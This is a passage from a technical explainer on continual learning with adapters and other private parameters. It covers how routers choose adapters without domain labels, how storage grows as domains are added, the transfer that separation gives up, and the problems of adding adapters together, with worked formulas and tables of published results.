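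That calculation shows that full fine-tuning found a high-rank solution, but not that every good solution has a high rank. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* similarly reports that full fine-tuning's weight change in Llama 2 needed 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter, yet a rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning on instructions. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, also found that the two methods change the weights in structurally different ways, so LoRA is unlikely to reproduce full fine-tuning's solution.

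The training settings could be part of the explanation. Dennis and colleagues used a single learning rate for LoRA, ten times that of full fine-tuning, as Thinking Machines Lab recommends. LoRA's loss on new conversations began to rise after the third pass through the data, which they take as a sign that training had finished and a different learning rate would not have helped. But a model that starts to overfit so early might well do better with a lower rate or stronger weight decay, as the flower adapters did.

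Their experiment does expose a weakness in the evidence that LoRA matches full fine-tuning. At rank 32, LoRA had a lower loss per token than full fine-tuning (0.81 against 0.89) but followed the procedure much less well. Thinking Machines Lab compared its supervised models by loss, so those results do not rule out such differences in behaviour. Its reinforcement learning experiments are more reliable evidence because they measured correct answers. A company with a long procedure that has many branches would do well to test complete conversations before relying on an adapter.

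LoRA's smaller changes can also be an advantage when someone uses the adapted model outside its domain. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes evidence that LoRA shifts a model's predictions less than full fine-tuning does during instruction tuning. Larger shifts tend to go with more forgetting.

### Many adapters on one base model

Private adapters make it practical to offer many versions of a large model. In Hu and colleagues' example, GPT-3 takes up 350 GB and a LoRA for it takes up 35 MB. A hundred fully fine-tuned copies would need about 35 TB of storage, while one base model with a hundred adapters needs about 354 GB. LoRA also reduced the memory needed to train GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, because the program does not have to keep gradients and optimiser data for the frozen weights. According to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the 2025 experiments,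 LoRA uses about 67% of the computation of full fine-tuning.

A server with many customers should keep $W_0$ and all the adapters separate in memory, because once it has merged the legal adapter into the base model, it can't process a medical request in the same batch. For each layer, it multiplies the inputs of the whole batch by $W_0$, calculates $BAx$ for each request with that request's own $A$ and $B$, and adds the two results. For the 4,096-by-4,096 matrix at rank 16, calculating $BAx$ adds 0.78% to the number of multiplications, but it takes more time than this figure suggests because it involves many small operations.

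According to Thinking Machines Lab, vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, work this way. Each request has to specify its adapter, which serves as the domain label. Adding a customer only requires loading one more small file.

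## Choosing the right private parameters without a domain label

A business customer can name its adapter with every request, but someone who points a phone camera at the roadside may not want to select "signs" or "flowers" first. The app then needs a router to choose the private parameters, and an intact adapter is useful only if the router selects it for the right inputs.

### The cost of a wrong choice

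Let $p$ be the router's hit rate, the share of inputs for which it picks the right adapter. Let $a$ be the accuracy on those inputs and $b$ the accuracy on the inputs that go to a wrong adapter. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

Suppose $a = 0.90$ and $b = 0.30$. A router that is right 99.8% of the time gives an accuracy of 0.899, almost the same as the 0.90 a domain label would give. A router that is right 80% of the time gives 0.78.

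$b$ depends on the domains. A flower adapter with its own output layer can't output "stop sign", so $b$ is zero when the domains have no classes in common. If one adapter is for signs in daylight and another is for the same signs in snow, the wrong adapter may still classify images correctly quite often.

A network with adapters can be less accurate than the shared network alone if the router often picks the wrong adapter. If the shared network alone has accuracy $c$, adapters help only when $p > (c-b)/(a-b)$. With $c = 0.70$ and the numbers above, the router has to be right more than two thirds of the time. Pham and colleagues' translation system fell below the threshold when it received random domain labels.

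Router errors can also bring back forgetting. Suppose the router sends 99.8% of road signs to the sign adapter when the app has two domains, but only 80% after the company adds eight more. Accuracy on signs falls from 0.90 to 0.78, although neither the shared weights nor the sign adapter has changed.

### Splitting the problem in two

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, analysed the class-incremental setting, where the network has to choose among the answers of all domains without a label. If every input belongs to exactly one domain, then

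$$P(\text{class } j \text{ of domain } k \mid x) = P(\text{class } j \mid x,\ \text{domain } k)\; P(\text{domain } k \mid x)$$

The first factor is prediction within a domain, which is all a network needs to do when it has the domain label. The second is identifying the domain. If the app gives a picture a 0.8 probability of being a road sign, and a 0.9 probability of being a stop sign if it is a road sign, the probability of "stop sign" is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

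Kim and colleagues measure each part by its cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Logarithms turn the product of the two probabilities into a sum, so if the loss within the domain is at most $\varepsilon$ and the loss from identifying the domain is at most $\delta$, the total loss is at most $\varepsilon + \delta$. If the total loss is at most $\eta$, each part's loss is also at most $\eta$, because a product of two probabilities can't be larger than either of them. A good result therefore requires both good prediction within domains and good identification of the domain, and having both is enough.

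Identifying the domain is hard to learn in sequence because the road-sign data are no longer available when the network trains on flowers. Kim and colleagues connect this problem with out-of-distribution detection, in which a model trained on one kind of data recognises inputs of a different kind. Each domain gets a detector that estimates the probability that an input belongs to it, and dividing these estimates by their sum gives a probability for each domain. They prove that good detectors lead to good identification, and vice versa.

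The bound gets weaker as domains are added. Suppose every detector gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.95. With ten domains, the right one gets a probability of 0.95/(0.95 + 9 × 0.05) = 0.68. With a hundred, it gets only 0.16. It still ranks first in this example, but an overconfident detector for another domain could overtake it.

To see how much the label matters, Kim and colleagues divided 100 kinds of small photograph into 10 or 20 domains. They tested HAT and SupSup, the masking methods described earlier, which forget almost nothing when given the label. They also combined each with CSI, a method for detecting unfamiliar pictures that uses rotated copies of a domain's pictures as examples of unfamiliar ones.

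| Method | 10 domains, with label | 10 domains, no label | 20 domains, with label | 20 domains, no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | 84.0% | 41.1% | 85.0% | 25.6% |
| SupSup | 87.9% | 44.6% | 91.6% | 34.7% |
| HAT with CSI | 92.0% | 63.3% | 94.3% | 54.6% |
| SupSup with CSI | 93.0% | 65.1% | 95.3% | 60.2% |

Without the label, HAT's accuracy on ten domains fell from 84.0% to 41.1%. Choosing the wrong domain always gives a wrong answer here, so HAT probably identified the right domain for about half the pictures (41.1/84.0 = 49%). CSI raised this share to about 69%. Using 20 smaller domains made the task easier with the label, because each domain had fewer classes to choose from, but harder without it.

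Separately trained models can also produce outputs on different scales, which makes them hard to compare. Rescaling each domain's outputs using 2,000 stored pictures raised HAT with CSI from 54.6% to 58.0% on 20 domains. In *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023) argue that ordinary detectors suit this problem poorly because they ignore such stored data and what the network has learned about its other domains. *Class Incremental Learning with Task-Specific Batch Normalization and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) adds an "unknown" answer to each domain's output layer and picks the domain where that answer is least likely.

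### A trained domain classifier

If data from all domains are available at the same time, the simplest router is an ordinary classifier. Rebuffi and colleagues trained one for their ten image collections, using a network half as deep as the main one. It identified the correct domain 99.8% of the time. Adding it increased the total size from 2 to 2.5 times that of a single network.

The decathlon score fell from 2,643 to 2,503, which Rebuffi and colleagues call a barely noticeable drop. Nearly all of it came from four domains: traffic signs (49 points), flowers (33), textures (24) and house numbers (22). The formula exaggerates the loss on traffic signs because it measures errors relative to a very low baseline. The scores imply that accuracy fell by only about 0.3 percentage points on signs, compared with about one percentage point on flowers and two on textures.

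A 0.2% routing error is too small to explain a two-point drop in accuracy on textures. The adapters named about 57% of textures correctly, so losing two points means that nearly 4% of texture pictures went to the wrong domain. The 99.8% routing accuracy may be an average over all pictures, in which small collections count for little. A company should therefore measure routing accuracy separately for each domain.

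### An autoencoder for each domain

*Expert Gate* (Aljundi, Chakravarty and Tuytelaars, 2016) describes a router that needs no data from earlier domains. Each domain has its own expert, a complete network, and its own autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The input is a list of features from a frozen image network, which the autoencoder compresses into 100 hidden units. Because there are so few hidden units, the autoencoder learns to reconstruct only the kind of picture it was trained on. A bird picture therefore has a lower reconstruction error in the bird autoencoder than in the car autoencoder.

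The program turns the errors $e_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(-e_i/2)}{\sum_j \exp(-e_j/2)}$$

Errors of 3, 5 and 9, for example, give probabilities of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. All autoencoders scale their inputs with the same ImageNet statistics so that their errors are comparable.

On three domains (scenes, birds and flowers), the autoencoder-based router picked the right expert for 99.2% of the test pictures. On six domains, it was right 97.6% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a classifier trained on the data from all six. When Aljundi and colleagues trained that classifier only on stored samples, it needed about 2,000 pictures per domain to come close to the router's accuracy.

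Running all six experts and taking the most confident answer gave an average accuracy of 48.7%, compared with 67.3% using the autoencoders to choose an expert. For pictures of human actions, the figures were 8.2% and 49.5%. An expert can be very confident about a picture unlike anything it was trained on, so its confidence is a poor guide to whether the picture belongs to its domain.

Autoencoders work less well on domains that look alike. Kim and colleagues report 43.2% for Expert Gate on handwritten digits split into five pairs, where HAT reached 81.9% without a special router. Each pair of digits shares most of its strokes with the other pairs, so an autoencoder trained on one pair can probably reconstruct the rest quite well. Each autoencoder also takes 28 MB, which is small compared with a 220 MB expert but large compared with many adapters.

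### Stored centres and prompt pools

If the shared network is frozen, a router can use its features directly. *S-Prompts Learning with Pre-trained Transformers* (Wang, Huang and Hong, 2022) uses prompts as private parameters. A prompt here is a short list of learned vectors that the program adds to the input of a frozen transformer. After training on a domain, the program clusters the frozen network's features for that domain's pictures and stores the cluster centres. For a new picture, it finds the nearest centre and uses the prompt and output layer for that centre's domain.

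The centres stay valid because the network that computes the features never changes. In the more accurate of the two versions, each domain adds 0.03% to the number of parameters. Wang and colleagues tested the method on domains that share the same answers, such as photographs and drawings of 345 kinds of object. They report that it performs well even when it picks the wrong domain, so $b$ is fairly high in this setting.

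*Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning* (2021) describes L2P, which keeps a pool of prompts, each with a key, a learned vector of the same length as a picture's feature vector. For each picture, L2P uses the prompts whose keys are most similar to the picture's feature vector. Training moves the selected keys towards the pictures that selected them. *CODA-Prompt* (2022) points out that this training of the keys is separate from the training on the answers, so a key can match a picture well even if its prompt isn't the most useful one.

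L2P doesn't assign each prompt to a domain. It can select an old prompt for a later picture, and training then changes that prompt, so the invariance proof doesn't apply. S-Prompts trains each domain's prompts separately and doesn't change them afterwards.

A single key may also represent a varied domain badly. *Consistent Prompting for Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning* (2024) therefore gives each class its own key, and *Multiple Queries with Multiple Keys* (2025) also replaces the single feature vector with multiple queries. *Consistent Prompting* also trains the output layers with randomly chosen prompts, so that they can often give the right answer even when the router picks the wrong prompt. In the accuracy formula, better keys raise $p$ and this training raises $b$.

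### A router can forget too

A trained router is also prone to forgetting, the problem that the private parameters were meant to solve. Suppose the company adds flowers to its app and updates its router, a domain classifier, on flower pictures alone. The right answer is "flowers" every time, so the classifier soon learns to give it for every picture, including road signs. The app then stops using the sign adapter, even though the adapter is still intact.

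GainLoRA, a 2025 method for language models, has this problem in a milder form. It gives every task its own LoRA and a small network, called a gate, that controls how strongly the LoRA acts on each input:

$$h = \Big(W_0 + \sum_{t} g_t(x)\, B_tA_t\Big)\, x$$

A new gate should be close to zero for inputs from old tasks, but its training data includes none of them. GainLoRA therefore restricts the gates' training with gradient projection. Rahimi Azghan, Gudur and colleagues (2026) object in *Latent-LoRA* that this adds a second continual-learning method to protect the first. Still, the restriction is easier to satisfy for a small gate than for a whole language model. In their tests on T5-Large, a mid-sized language model, GainLoRA's forgetting was only 0.7 to 2.1 points.

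### Routing by stored statistics

Latent-LoRA avoids the problem by using a router that gradient descent never trains. Rahimi Azghan and colleagues freeze the language model's token embeddings and average them over the input, which gives one vector $\phi(x)$. After each task, the program describes the vectors of that task's training examples as a mixture of several bell-shaped clusters and stores the centres $\mu_{t,k}$ and weights $\pi_{t,k}$. All clusters have the same shape, given by a covariance matrix $C$ that the program can update without the old data. The probability of task $t$ is then

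$$p(t \mid x) = \frac{p(\phi(x) \mid t)}{\sum_s p(\phi(x) \mid s)}, \qquad p(\phi \mid t) = \sum_k \pi_{t,k}\, \mathcal{N}(\phi \mid \mu_{t,k}, C)$$

The program then blends the adapters in proportion to these probabilities. The adapters are small because, for each weight matrix, Latent-LoRA keeps the 32 strongest directions of the original matrix fixed and trains only a 32-by-32 table that recombines them. Each task's adapters have 147,000 parameters in T5-Large, compared with 2.36 million for a rank-8 LoRA.

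The table gives results on two benchmarks of 15 tasks each. SuperNI mixes tasks such as dialogue, summarisation and question answering, while Long Sequence contains only classification tasks. Each cell shows the average final score and then the forgetting, in points. O-LoRA, described earlier, adds up all its adapters for every input.

| Method | SuperNI | Long Sequence |
|---|---|---|
| O-LoRA | 27.9, 17.2 | 71.3, 3.4 |
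| Latent-LoRA's adapters, added up | 33.3, 12.9 | 70.1, 3.0 |
| GainLoRA | 46.8, 2.1 | 78.2, 0.7 |
| Latent-LoRA | 48.6, 0.01 | 80.0, 0.6 |

The second and fourth rows use the same kind of adapter, so the router accounts for about 15 points on SuperNI and 10 on Long Sequence. The router gave the correct SuperNI task a probability close to 1 for nearly every input, which was probably easier because a task's prompts tend to repeat the same instruction. On Long Sequence, its output was less certain for a few tasks.

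An average of token embeddings ignores word order, so the router in effect compares vocabularies. Rahimi Azghan and colleagues acknowledge that it may confuse tasks with very similar inputs, such as two sentiment tasks on different kinds of review. Adding a task can also change how old inputs are routed, even though the router isn't trained, because the new task changes $C$ and becomes another possible match for those inputs. The router can also be much larger than the adapters. For Llama 2 13B, $C$ has 5,120 × 5,120 entries, or about 26 million, while each task's adapter has 82,000 parameters.

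### Identifying tasks from learned interventions

*CRAFT* (Hossen, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) trains a router, but not in sequence. It freezes the model's weights and learns interventions, small edits to the activity passed from layer to layer. Tasks on which the model should behave similarly share an intervention, and each task also has private parameters in the deepest layers. Because the shared intervention alone is not enough, the router has to identify the exact task.

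To choose private parameters without a domain label, the program runs the prompt through the model once with each shared intervention switched on. Each intervention has its own linear classifier, which receives the activity recorded at the last 15 tokens in every layer during that run. The program then averages the classifiers' probabilities for each task. Whenever a new task arrives, it discards the old classifiers and fits new ones on 64 stored prompts from each task. This is joint training on a very small scale, so the classifiers can't forget a task whose prompts the company has kept.

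On eight tasks with Llama 3.2 1B, the router correctly identified the task for 510 of 512 single prompts. When it averaged over 16 prompts from the same task, it was right in all 32 cases. Hossen and colleagues used these averages in their main comparison with other ways of choosing the parameters.

| Choice of parameters | Average score | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Correct task, given by a label | 39.5 | 2.4 |
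| Correct shared part only, given by a label | 33.8 | 7.1 |
| Average of all shared parts | 32.4 | 12.4 |
| Shared part with the lowest perplexity | 25.6 | 15.5 |
| CRAFT's router | 39.5 | 2.4 |

Since the router did as well as a label, the remaining 2.4 points of forgetting came from tasks changing the interventions they share. Choosing by perplexity gave the same shared part for all eight tasks, which was correct for only three of them. The experts' confidence was similarly unreliable in Expert Gate.

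The eight tasks are easy to tell apart, since they include Chinese opinions, Python code and German news. The method also requires a company to keep 64 prompts per task, which may not be allowed for patient records. Each request needs one extra pass through the model for every shared intervention, though these passes don't generate text.

### Adapters that respond to local text patterns

A router usually makes one decision for the whole input. The Engram Adapter in Hou and Wang's *When to Adapt* (2026) instead works on sequences of two or three tokens, looking up each one in four tables. A fixed formula assigns the sequence to one of 90,007 slots in each table, and training marks every slot it uses. After training, the adapter retrieves a correction for a sequence only if all four of its slots are marked. A learned gate then scales the correction.

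Hou and Wang trained adapters for Qwen3 8B on 10,000 news articles sorted by topic, then tested the model on news and three other subjects.

| Method | News | Medicine | Science | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.5% | 55.5% | 89.8% | 71.9% |
| LoRA | 90.3% | 57.9% | 90.5% | 44.7% |
| LoRA with a tenth of the learning rate | 87.0% | 57.3% | 89.7% | 61.1% |
| Engram Adapter | 86.5% | 56.8% | 89.5% | 72.5% |

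With the lower learning rate, LoRA learned the news task about as well as the Engram Adapter but lost more than ten points on law. The Engram Adapter did better only on the legal tests, and LoRA did slightly better on medicine and science. Each row of results comes from a single training run. A company with a reliable label or router could also switch the LoRA off for legal questions.

The patterns are not very selective. In experiments with the smaller Qwen3 4B, the news adapter matched 28% of the tokens in medical questions, and a medical adapter matched 26% of the tokens in news. Different domains share many ordinary phrases, and unrelated sequences can land in marked slots. Even so, the corrections averaged only about 0.08% of the size of the activity they changed. Hou and Wang attribute this small size to the gate and to unrelated corrections partly cancelling out. But the gate's average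 value at matching tokens was 0.64 to 0.69, so it removed only about a third of each correction, and most of the reduction must have another cause.

Small corrections can still change answers. With the news adapter on, 3.8% of the medical answers went from right to wrong, and almost as many went from wrong to right, so accuracy stayed at 53.6%. Keeping the same average accuracy is a weaker form of retention than switching the adapter off, which leaves every answer unchanged.

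Hou and Wang also ended every news prompt with the same instruction to choose a category, and every medical prompt with a different fixed instruction, so the adapters may partly have learned to recognise the instructions. They did not test several adapters together. The method used 154 million parameters in the smaller model, more than a rank-64 LoRA, and made text generation about 22% slower.

### Inputs from two domains or from none

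A photograph of people cooking in a kitchen could belong to the "scenes" collection or to "actions". Aljundi and colleagues note that even people find some of Expert Gate's mistakes hard to avoid. They therefore tried running every expert with a probability above 0.1, which affected 3.7% of the test pictures and raised average accuracy from 67.3% to 68.2%. But they counted only the answer from the expert for the picture's own collection, so running an extra expert could never lower the score. An application would still have to show both answers or choose between them.

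Latent-LoRA blends adapters in such cases, which can cause a small error on every input instead of a large error on a few. In the two-weight example, B's private correction is (−0.5, 0). If the router gives B a probability of 0.2 for A's input, the blended correction is (−0.1, 0), and A's output is 0.9. Picking only the most probable domain would have kept the output at the correct value of 1.

Some inputs belong to no known domain. The probabilities in Expert Gate and Latent-LoRA always add up to 1, so even a photograph of a cat goes to one of the phone app's adapters. *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) distinguishes between an input that is foreign to one task, which helps to identify the right task, and an input unlike anything the system has learned. To detect the second kind, a program has to check the scores before it rescales them into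 probabilities. If every autoencoder reconstructs the picture badly, for instance, the app could decline to answer. A language model could use its frozen weights without an adapter.

When all domains share the same classes, the private parameters of the nearest known domain may work well enough on an unfamiliar one. CORe50, one of the datasets Wang and colleagues used, contains pictures of 50 kinds of object in 11 settings. The network is trained on eight settings and tested on the other three, so every test picture comes from an unfamiliar domain. A prompt learned in a similar setting can still help the network recognise a cup, but not a kind of object that was missing from the training data.

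### Domains without a clear boundary

Successive datasets often overlap. Kim and colleagues give the example of one dataset with dogs, cats and tigers, followed by another with dogs, computers and cars. They treat the new dogs as extra data for the first task, which keeps the classes separate and so preserves the decomposition they use. But their theorems concern a finished model, not how to train it. To learn from the new dogs, a company would have to retrain the first task's private parameters, which could make the model less accurate on cats and tigers.

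Gradual change is even harder to handle because there is no obvious moment to freeze one set of private parameters and start another. For example, the readings of a machine's sensor may drift over several years as it wears out. Latent-LoRA fits its clusters at the end of each task, and Hossen and colleagues state that CRAFT needs known task boundaries. L2P can train without them because it picks prompts for each input separately, but it lets later inputs change old prompts.

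A company can draw the boundaries itself, for example by starting a new adapter whenever new data differ from the current adapter's data by more than a set amount. CRAFT makes a similar decision for whole tasks. It first trains a trial intervention for 100 steps and measures how much the resulting answers differ from those of each existing shared intervention. If the smallest difference is above 0.7, the task gets a new intervention. Hossen and colleagues point out that an unnecessary split only takes up storage, while wrongly joining two tasks can cause forgetting.

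In their test of cut-offs, 0.3 led to seven shared interventions for the eight tasks and an average score of 45.4. The usual 0.7 led to six and a score of 45.9, and 1.0 led to five and a score of 42.0. These are single runs, but they suggest using a low cut-off when in doubt. For a slowly drifting sensor, a low cut-off would produce many adapters with very similar inputs, which are the hardest for a router to tell apart. Picking the wrong one of these should matter less, because adapters trained on nearly the same readings usually give nearly the same answer.

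## What private parameters cost and leave unsolved

A network with private parameters keeps its old answers because later training doesn't change any of the parameters that produce them. This arguably avoids forgetting rather than solving it, since the shared weights are no better than before at absorbing new data. How much this matters in practice depends on what a company gives up by never changing those weights.

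### Storage that grows with every domain

If the private parameters of one domain take up a fraction $c$ of the shared network's size, a system with $T$ added domains needs

$$1 + cT$$

networks' worth of parameters. For the residual adapters of Rebuffi and colleagues, $c$ is 0.11, so ten domains need about 2 networks' worth and a hundred need about 12. A hundred separate networks would need 100.

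Smaller adapters slow this growth. In *Using Adapters to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, Vander Eeckt and Van hamme (2022) gave a speech recogniser a small set of adapters for each accent or style of speech. The table compares these adapters with designs from earlier sections.

| Private parameters | Size per domain, relative to the shared network | Added domains that double the total |
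|---|---|---|
| Residual adapters for images | 11% | 9 |
| Piggyback's masks | 3% | 32 |
| Speech adapters, Dutch model | 0.75% | 132 |
| Speech adapters, English model | 0.43% | 230 |
| LoRA for GPT-3 | 0.01% | 10,000 |

Adapters of this kind take up little storage for a few dozen domains, and they can take up less than the old data kept for replay. The 2,000 recordings that Vander Eeckt and Van hamme stored for their replay experiments took up as much space as 1.66 copies of the English model, or 382 sets of adapters.

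Storage becomes a serious problem when each domain is very small. *Microfitting* (2026) describes a system with a separate adapter for every document. If each adapter took 35 MB, like a LoRA for GPT-3, a million documents would need 35 TB. Computation can also grow, as in TUNA, a modular method for images that runs the network once for every task it has learned and then once more. *One Adapter, One Pass* (2026) reports experiments in which a single adapter was more accurate than TUNA and used about an eleventh of the energy.

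Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ChainLoRA* that adding modules mainly delays running out of capacity and does little to improve the use of existing capacity. The formula supports this objection because $T$ counts datasets regardless of how much new knowledge each one contains. If the phone-app company adds road signs from ten neighbouring countries as ten domains, it needs ten adapters, even though most of the signs are nearly the same. A jointly trained network would learn the common signs once.

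### Gains that separate domains cannot share

Because backward transfer is provably exactly zero, training on a new domain can neither harm nor improve performance on earlier ones. Fully separate models also lose forward transfer, so learning earlier domains doesn't help with later ones.

*Boosting-inspired online learning with transfer for railway maintenance* (2025) gives an idea of how much accuracy a model can lose by not sharing information between domains. It compares a model that shares this information with an isolated one that trains only on the current domain. The isolated model forgot nothing, but its accuracy on newly learned domains was 0.54, compared with 0.73 for the sharing model, whose forgetting was negligible (0.0003).

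In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) ran a larger industrial test, using five years of maintenance data on 25 product configurations from Bosch, the engineering company. New configurations kept entering production while old ones stayed in use, and there was too much sensor data to keep it all and retrain repeatedly. Feuerriegel combined continual-learning methods with robust optimisation, a way of making decisions that hold up when predictions are somewhat wrong. Compared with baselines that included ordinary fine-tuning, domain adaptation, online learning and a separate model for each configuration, the continual-learning methods predicted better and reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40%.

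This is good evidence that keeping a separate model per configuration can be the wrong choice, even where the domains have obvious names. But the 40% compares a group of methods with a mixed set of baselines, so it doesn't measure how much Bosch loses by using separate models in particular. It also isn't evidence against small adapters on a shared network, which are themselves a continual-learning method and benefit from whatever the shared network has learned. A separate model can learn only from its own configuration's records, and a new product may have very few.

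Another method tried at Bosch, ReCL, also stores no old data. According to MCML, a machine-learning research centre in Munich, it uses the trained model itself as the memory and brought large gains in predictive maintenance.

Sharing weights helps only if training preserves what the weights have learned. *Does Continual Anomaly Detection Require Continual Training?* (2026) studies cameras that look for defects in factory products. On MVTec, a standard set of product photographs, a shared detector trained jointly on real pictures of all the products beat separate detectors. A shared detector trained on one product after another, with generated pictures replacing the real pictures of earlier products, did worse than both. Separate detectors therefore missed a possible gain, but a manufacturer could have had that gain only by keeping its old pictures.

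When adapters are added to a good shared network, keeping the shared weights fixed may lose little accuracy. Rebuffi and colleagues found that jointly retraining those weights raised mean accuracy by only 0.3 points.

Unfreezing old private parameters does not by itself recover the lost transfer. *Turning Back Without Forgetting* (2026) tested this with learned prompts. Training an old task's prompt on a new, unrelated task made the model worse at the old one. Even when the two tasks were related, the old task did not benefit, because the new gradients also overwrote directions in the prompt that it needed. The paper concludes that a method has to choose which old tasks to update and then limit how their prompts change. Similar subject matter does not reliably indicate which tasks to choose.

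### A frozen base grows out of date

An adapter works with the features the frozen network computes. If an important feature is missing, a small adapter may be unable to supply it. Piggyback's error on birds, for example, was ten points higher when its frozen network had learned to recognise scenes instead of objects.

*OPUS* (2026) found a similar limit in networks that predict physical fields, such as the flow of water or of air around a wing. Frozen modules trained on earlier kinds of equation mostly did worse on an unfamiliar kind than a network trained from scratch. The exception was shallow water with only two simulated examples, and with four, training from scratch was better. The frozen features also came last among the methods tested with only 25 wing shapes to learn from, even though reuse should help most when data are scarce.

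A frozen language model also goes out of date. If its training text ends in 2017, it contains nothing about Covid-19. A company can teach its legal adapter about the pandemic, but it then has to teach the medical and insurance adapters the same facts separately. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other machines, lists this as a basic limit of isolation, since training can't improve frozen components.

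Eventually the company will want a newer base model, and its old adapters will not fit it. Let $W_0$ be a weight matrix in the old base and $W^*$ the matrix that would suit the domain. Training finds a correction $\Delta$ close to $W^* - W_0$. If the company adds this correction to the corresponding matrix $W_0'$ in a new base, the result is

$$W_0' + \Delta \approx W^* + (W_0' - W_0)$$

The weights are now wrong by the full difference between the old and new bases, even if the new base is better. In the two-weight model, the shared weights were (0.5, 0.5) and B's correction was (−0.5, 0). Suppose the company replaces the shared weights with (0, 1), which give the right answers for both A and B without any correction. The old correction still subtracts 0.5 from the first weight to fix an error that the new base doesn't have, so B's weights become (−0.5, 1) and its output is −0.5 instead of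 0.

Two independently trained networks differ even more than this. One might represent redness in channel 2 and the other in channel 90, or across several channels. An adapter that suppresses channel 2 to reduce redness in the first network would then suppress something unrelated in the second. If the second network's layers have a different width, the adapter's matrices have the wrong shape.

Small changes to the base are less harmful. For an input $x$, the error they introduce in the layer is $(W_0' - W_0)\,x$, which stays small if the weights move only a little, or mainly in directions that the domain's inputs don't use. But anything fitted to the old features still loses some accuracy. *One Adapter, One Pass* measured this loss for a single adapter that keeps training while the system stores statistics of each old class's features. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and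 other renditions of objects, continued training improved the features by more than two points. But the stored statistics had become outdated, which lowered accuracy by 2.2 points and cancelled almost all of the gain. Recomputing the statistics would have removed the loss, but that requires the old images.

Private parameters make it possible to learn a new domain without old data, but improving the base model that all the domains share usually requires those data again. A company that changes its base model can either retrain every adapter, which requires the old data, or keep running the old base for the old domains, which means storing and serving two large models. *Microfitting* avoids this problem because its documents remain available, so the system can regenerate any document's adapter. It adopts a new training recipe only if adapters made with it do better than the current ones on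 new test questions.

### One adapter for every domain

Private parameters prevent forgetting only while they are trained on a single subject. If a LoRA trained on one subject is then trained on a second, its parameters are no longer private, and it can forget the first. Some confusion on this point comes from "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" (Biderman et al., 2024), whose comparison with full fine-tuning describes only how much a model loses when it learns one new subject.

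*Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026) describes a robot-control model trained in five simulated environments, one after another. With a single LoRA, backward transfer was −18.2 points, and 34.7% of the earlier tasks lost more than five points. With a separate memory that grew with each environment, backward transfer was −0.5 points, and 2.1% of the earlier tasks lost more than five points.

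Leaving an adapter on for input unrelated to its domain can also damage the base model's abilities. Wi and Park (2026), in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, tracked the singular values of a LoRA, which measure how strongly it responds to each of its patterns. As these values grew during fine-tuning, the model got worse at predicting its pretraining text. Limiting their size made this decline smaller.

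Other methods write new knowledge into a part of the model that only some inputs use. Sparse memory fine-tuning, which Jessy Lin and others proposed in 2025, updates a small number of entries in a large memory. In *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, Wu (2026) tested a related idea on a 48-layer language model with an existing n-gram memory, a large lookup table for short sequences of tokens. Wu compared three ways of training the model on seven tasks in a row: changing only the table entries that each task's text used, training a single LoRA throughout, and training a new LoRA for each task and merging it into the weights before the next.

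Wu measured how much the activity just before the output layer had changed on general mathematics and programming questions, which were not among the seven tasks.

| What Wu trained | Change on mathematics | Change on code |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram table only | 26% | 15% |
| New LoRA per task, merged | 64% | 35% |
| One LoRA throughout | 97% | 39% |

The change caused by the n-gram table stopped growing after the first task, while both kinds of LoRA kept moving the model away from its original state. Training the table also left the model's general abilities almost intact, but it learned the new tasks less well and forgot earlier ones among the seven as badly as the single LoRA did. Merged LoRAs preserved these tasks best, even though they changed the model's general activity much more than the table did.

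The table protects an old answer completely if later training never changes the entries it depends on. General questions rarely use the entries that a new task rewrites, but the tasks share many entries with one another, so a later task overwrites what an earlier one stored. Across tasks and methods, forgetting rose with the change in activity on the old task's own inputs (rank correlation 0.85), which can be large even when activity on general inputs changes little. Wu regards the remaining interference as a problem of managing the memory, for instance by giving it more capacity or better addresses. That may be right, but the more completely the addresses separate the tasks, the more the table resembles a set of private parameters with a built-in router.

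### Adding adapters together

Several methods train a separate adapter for each domain and then combine them all into one model, so that it needs no domain label. This gives up the protection that separation provided. *SPACE-LoRA* (2026) writes out the reason for a single layer. If a new LoRA with matrices $A$ and $B$ stays on while the network processes an old input $x$, it changes the layer's output by

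$$\Delta h = \gamma\, B A x$$

even if every earlier adapter is frozen. In the two-weight model, B's private correction was (−0.5, 0) and C's was (0.5, 0). Added together they cancel, and the output for both domains is 0.5, although B needs 0 and C needs 1. No better way of merging could help here, because B and C have the same input and only the domain label distinguishes them.

To reduce the interference, O-LoRA keeps the rows of each new $A$ at right angles to those of earlier ones, but this doesn't guarantee that $Ax$ is zero for an old input. Suppose the old adapter responds to the direction (1, 0) and the new one to (0, 1). These directions are at right angles, but an old input of (1, 1) activates both adapters. This remaining interference helps to explain why O-LoRA still lost 12.4 points per task on the 15-task sequence described earlier.

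Yin and colleagues also object that O-LoRA forces related tasks apart when they ought to share directions. If a company split one dataset in half and trained on each half in turn, the second half would have to use new directions for the same knowledge. The number of new directions is also limited. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, 256 adapters of rank 16 at right angles to one another would use up every direction, and the useful ones might run out much sooner. Yin and colleagues call this crowding, and expect it to cause more forgetting as task sequences get longer.

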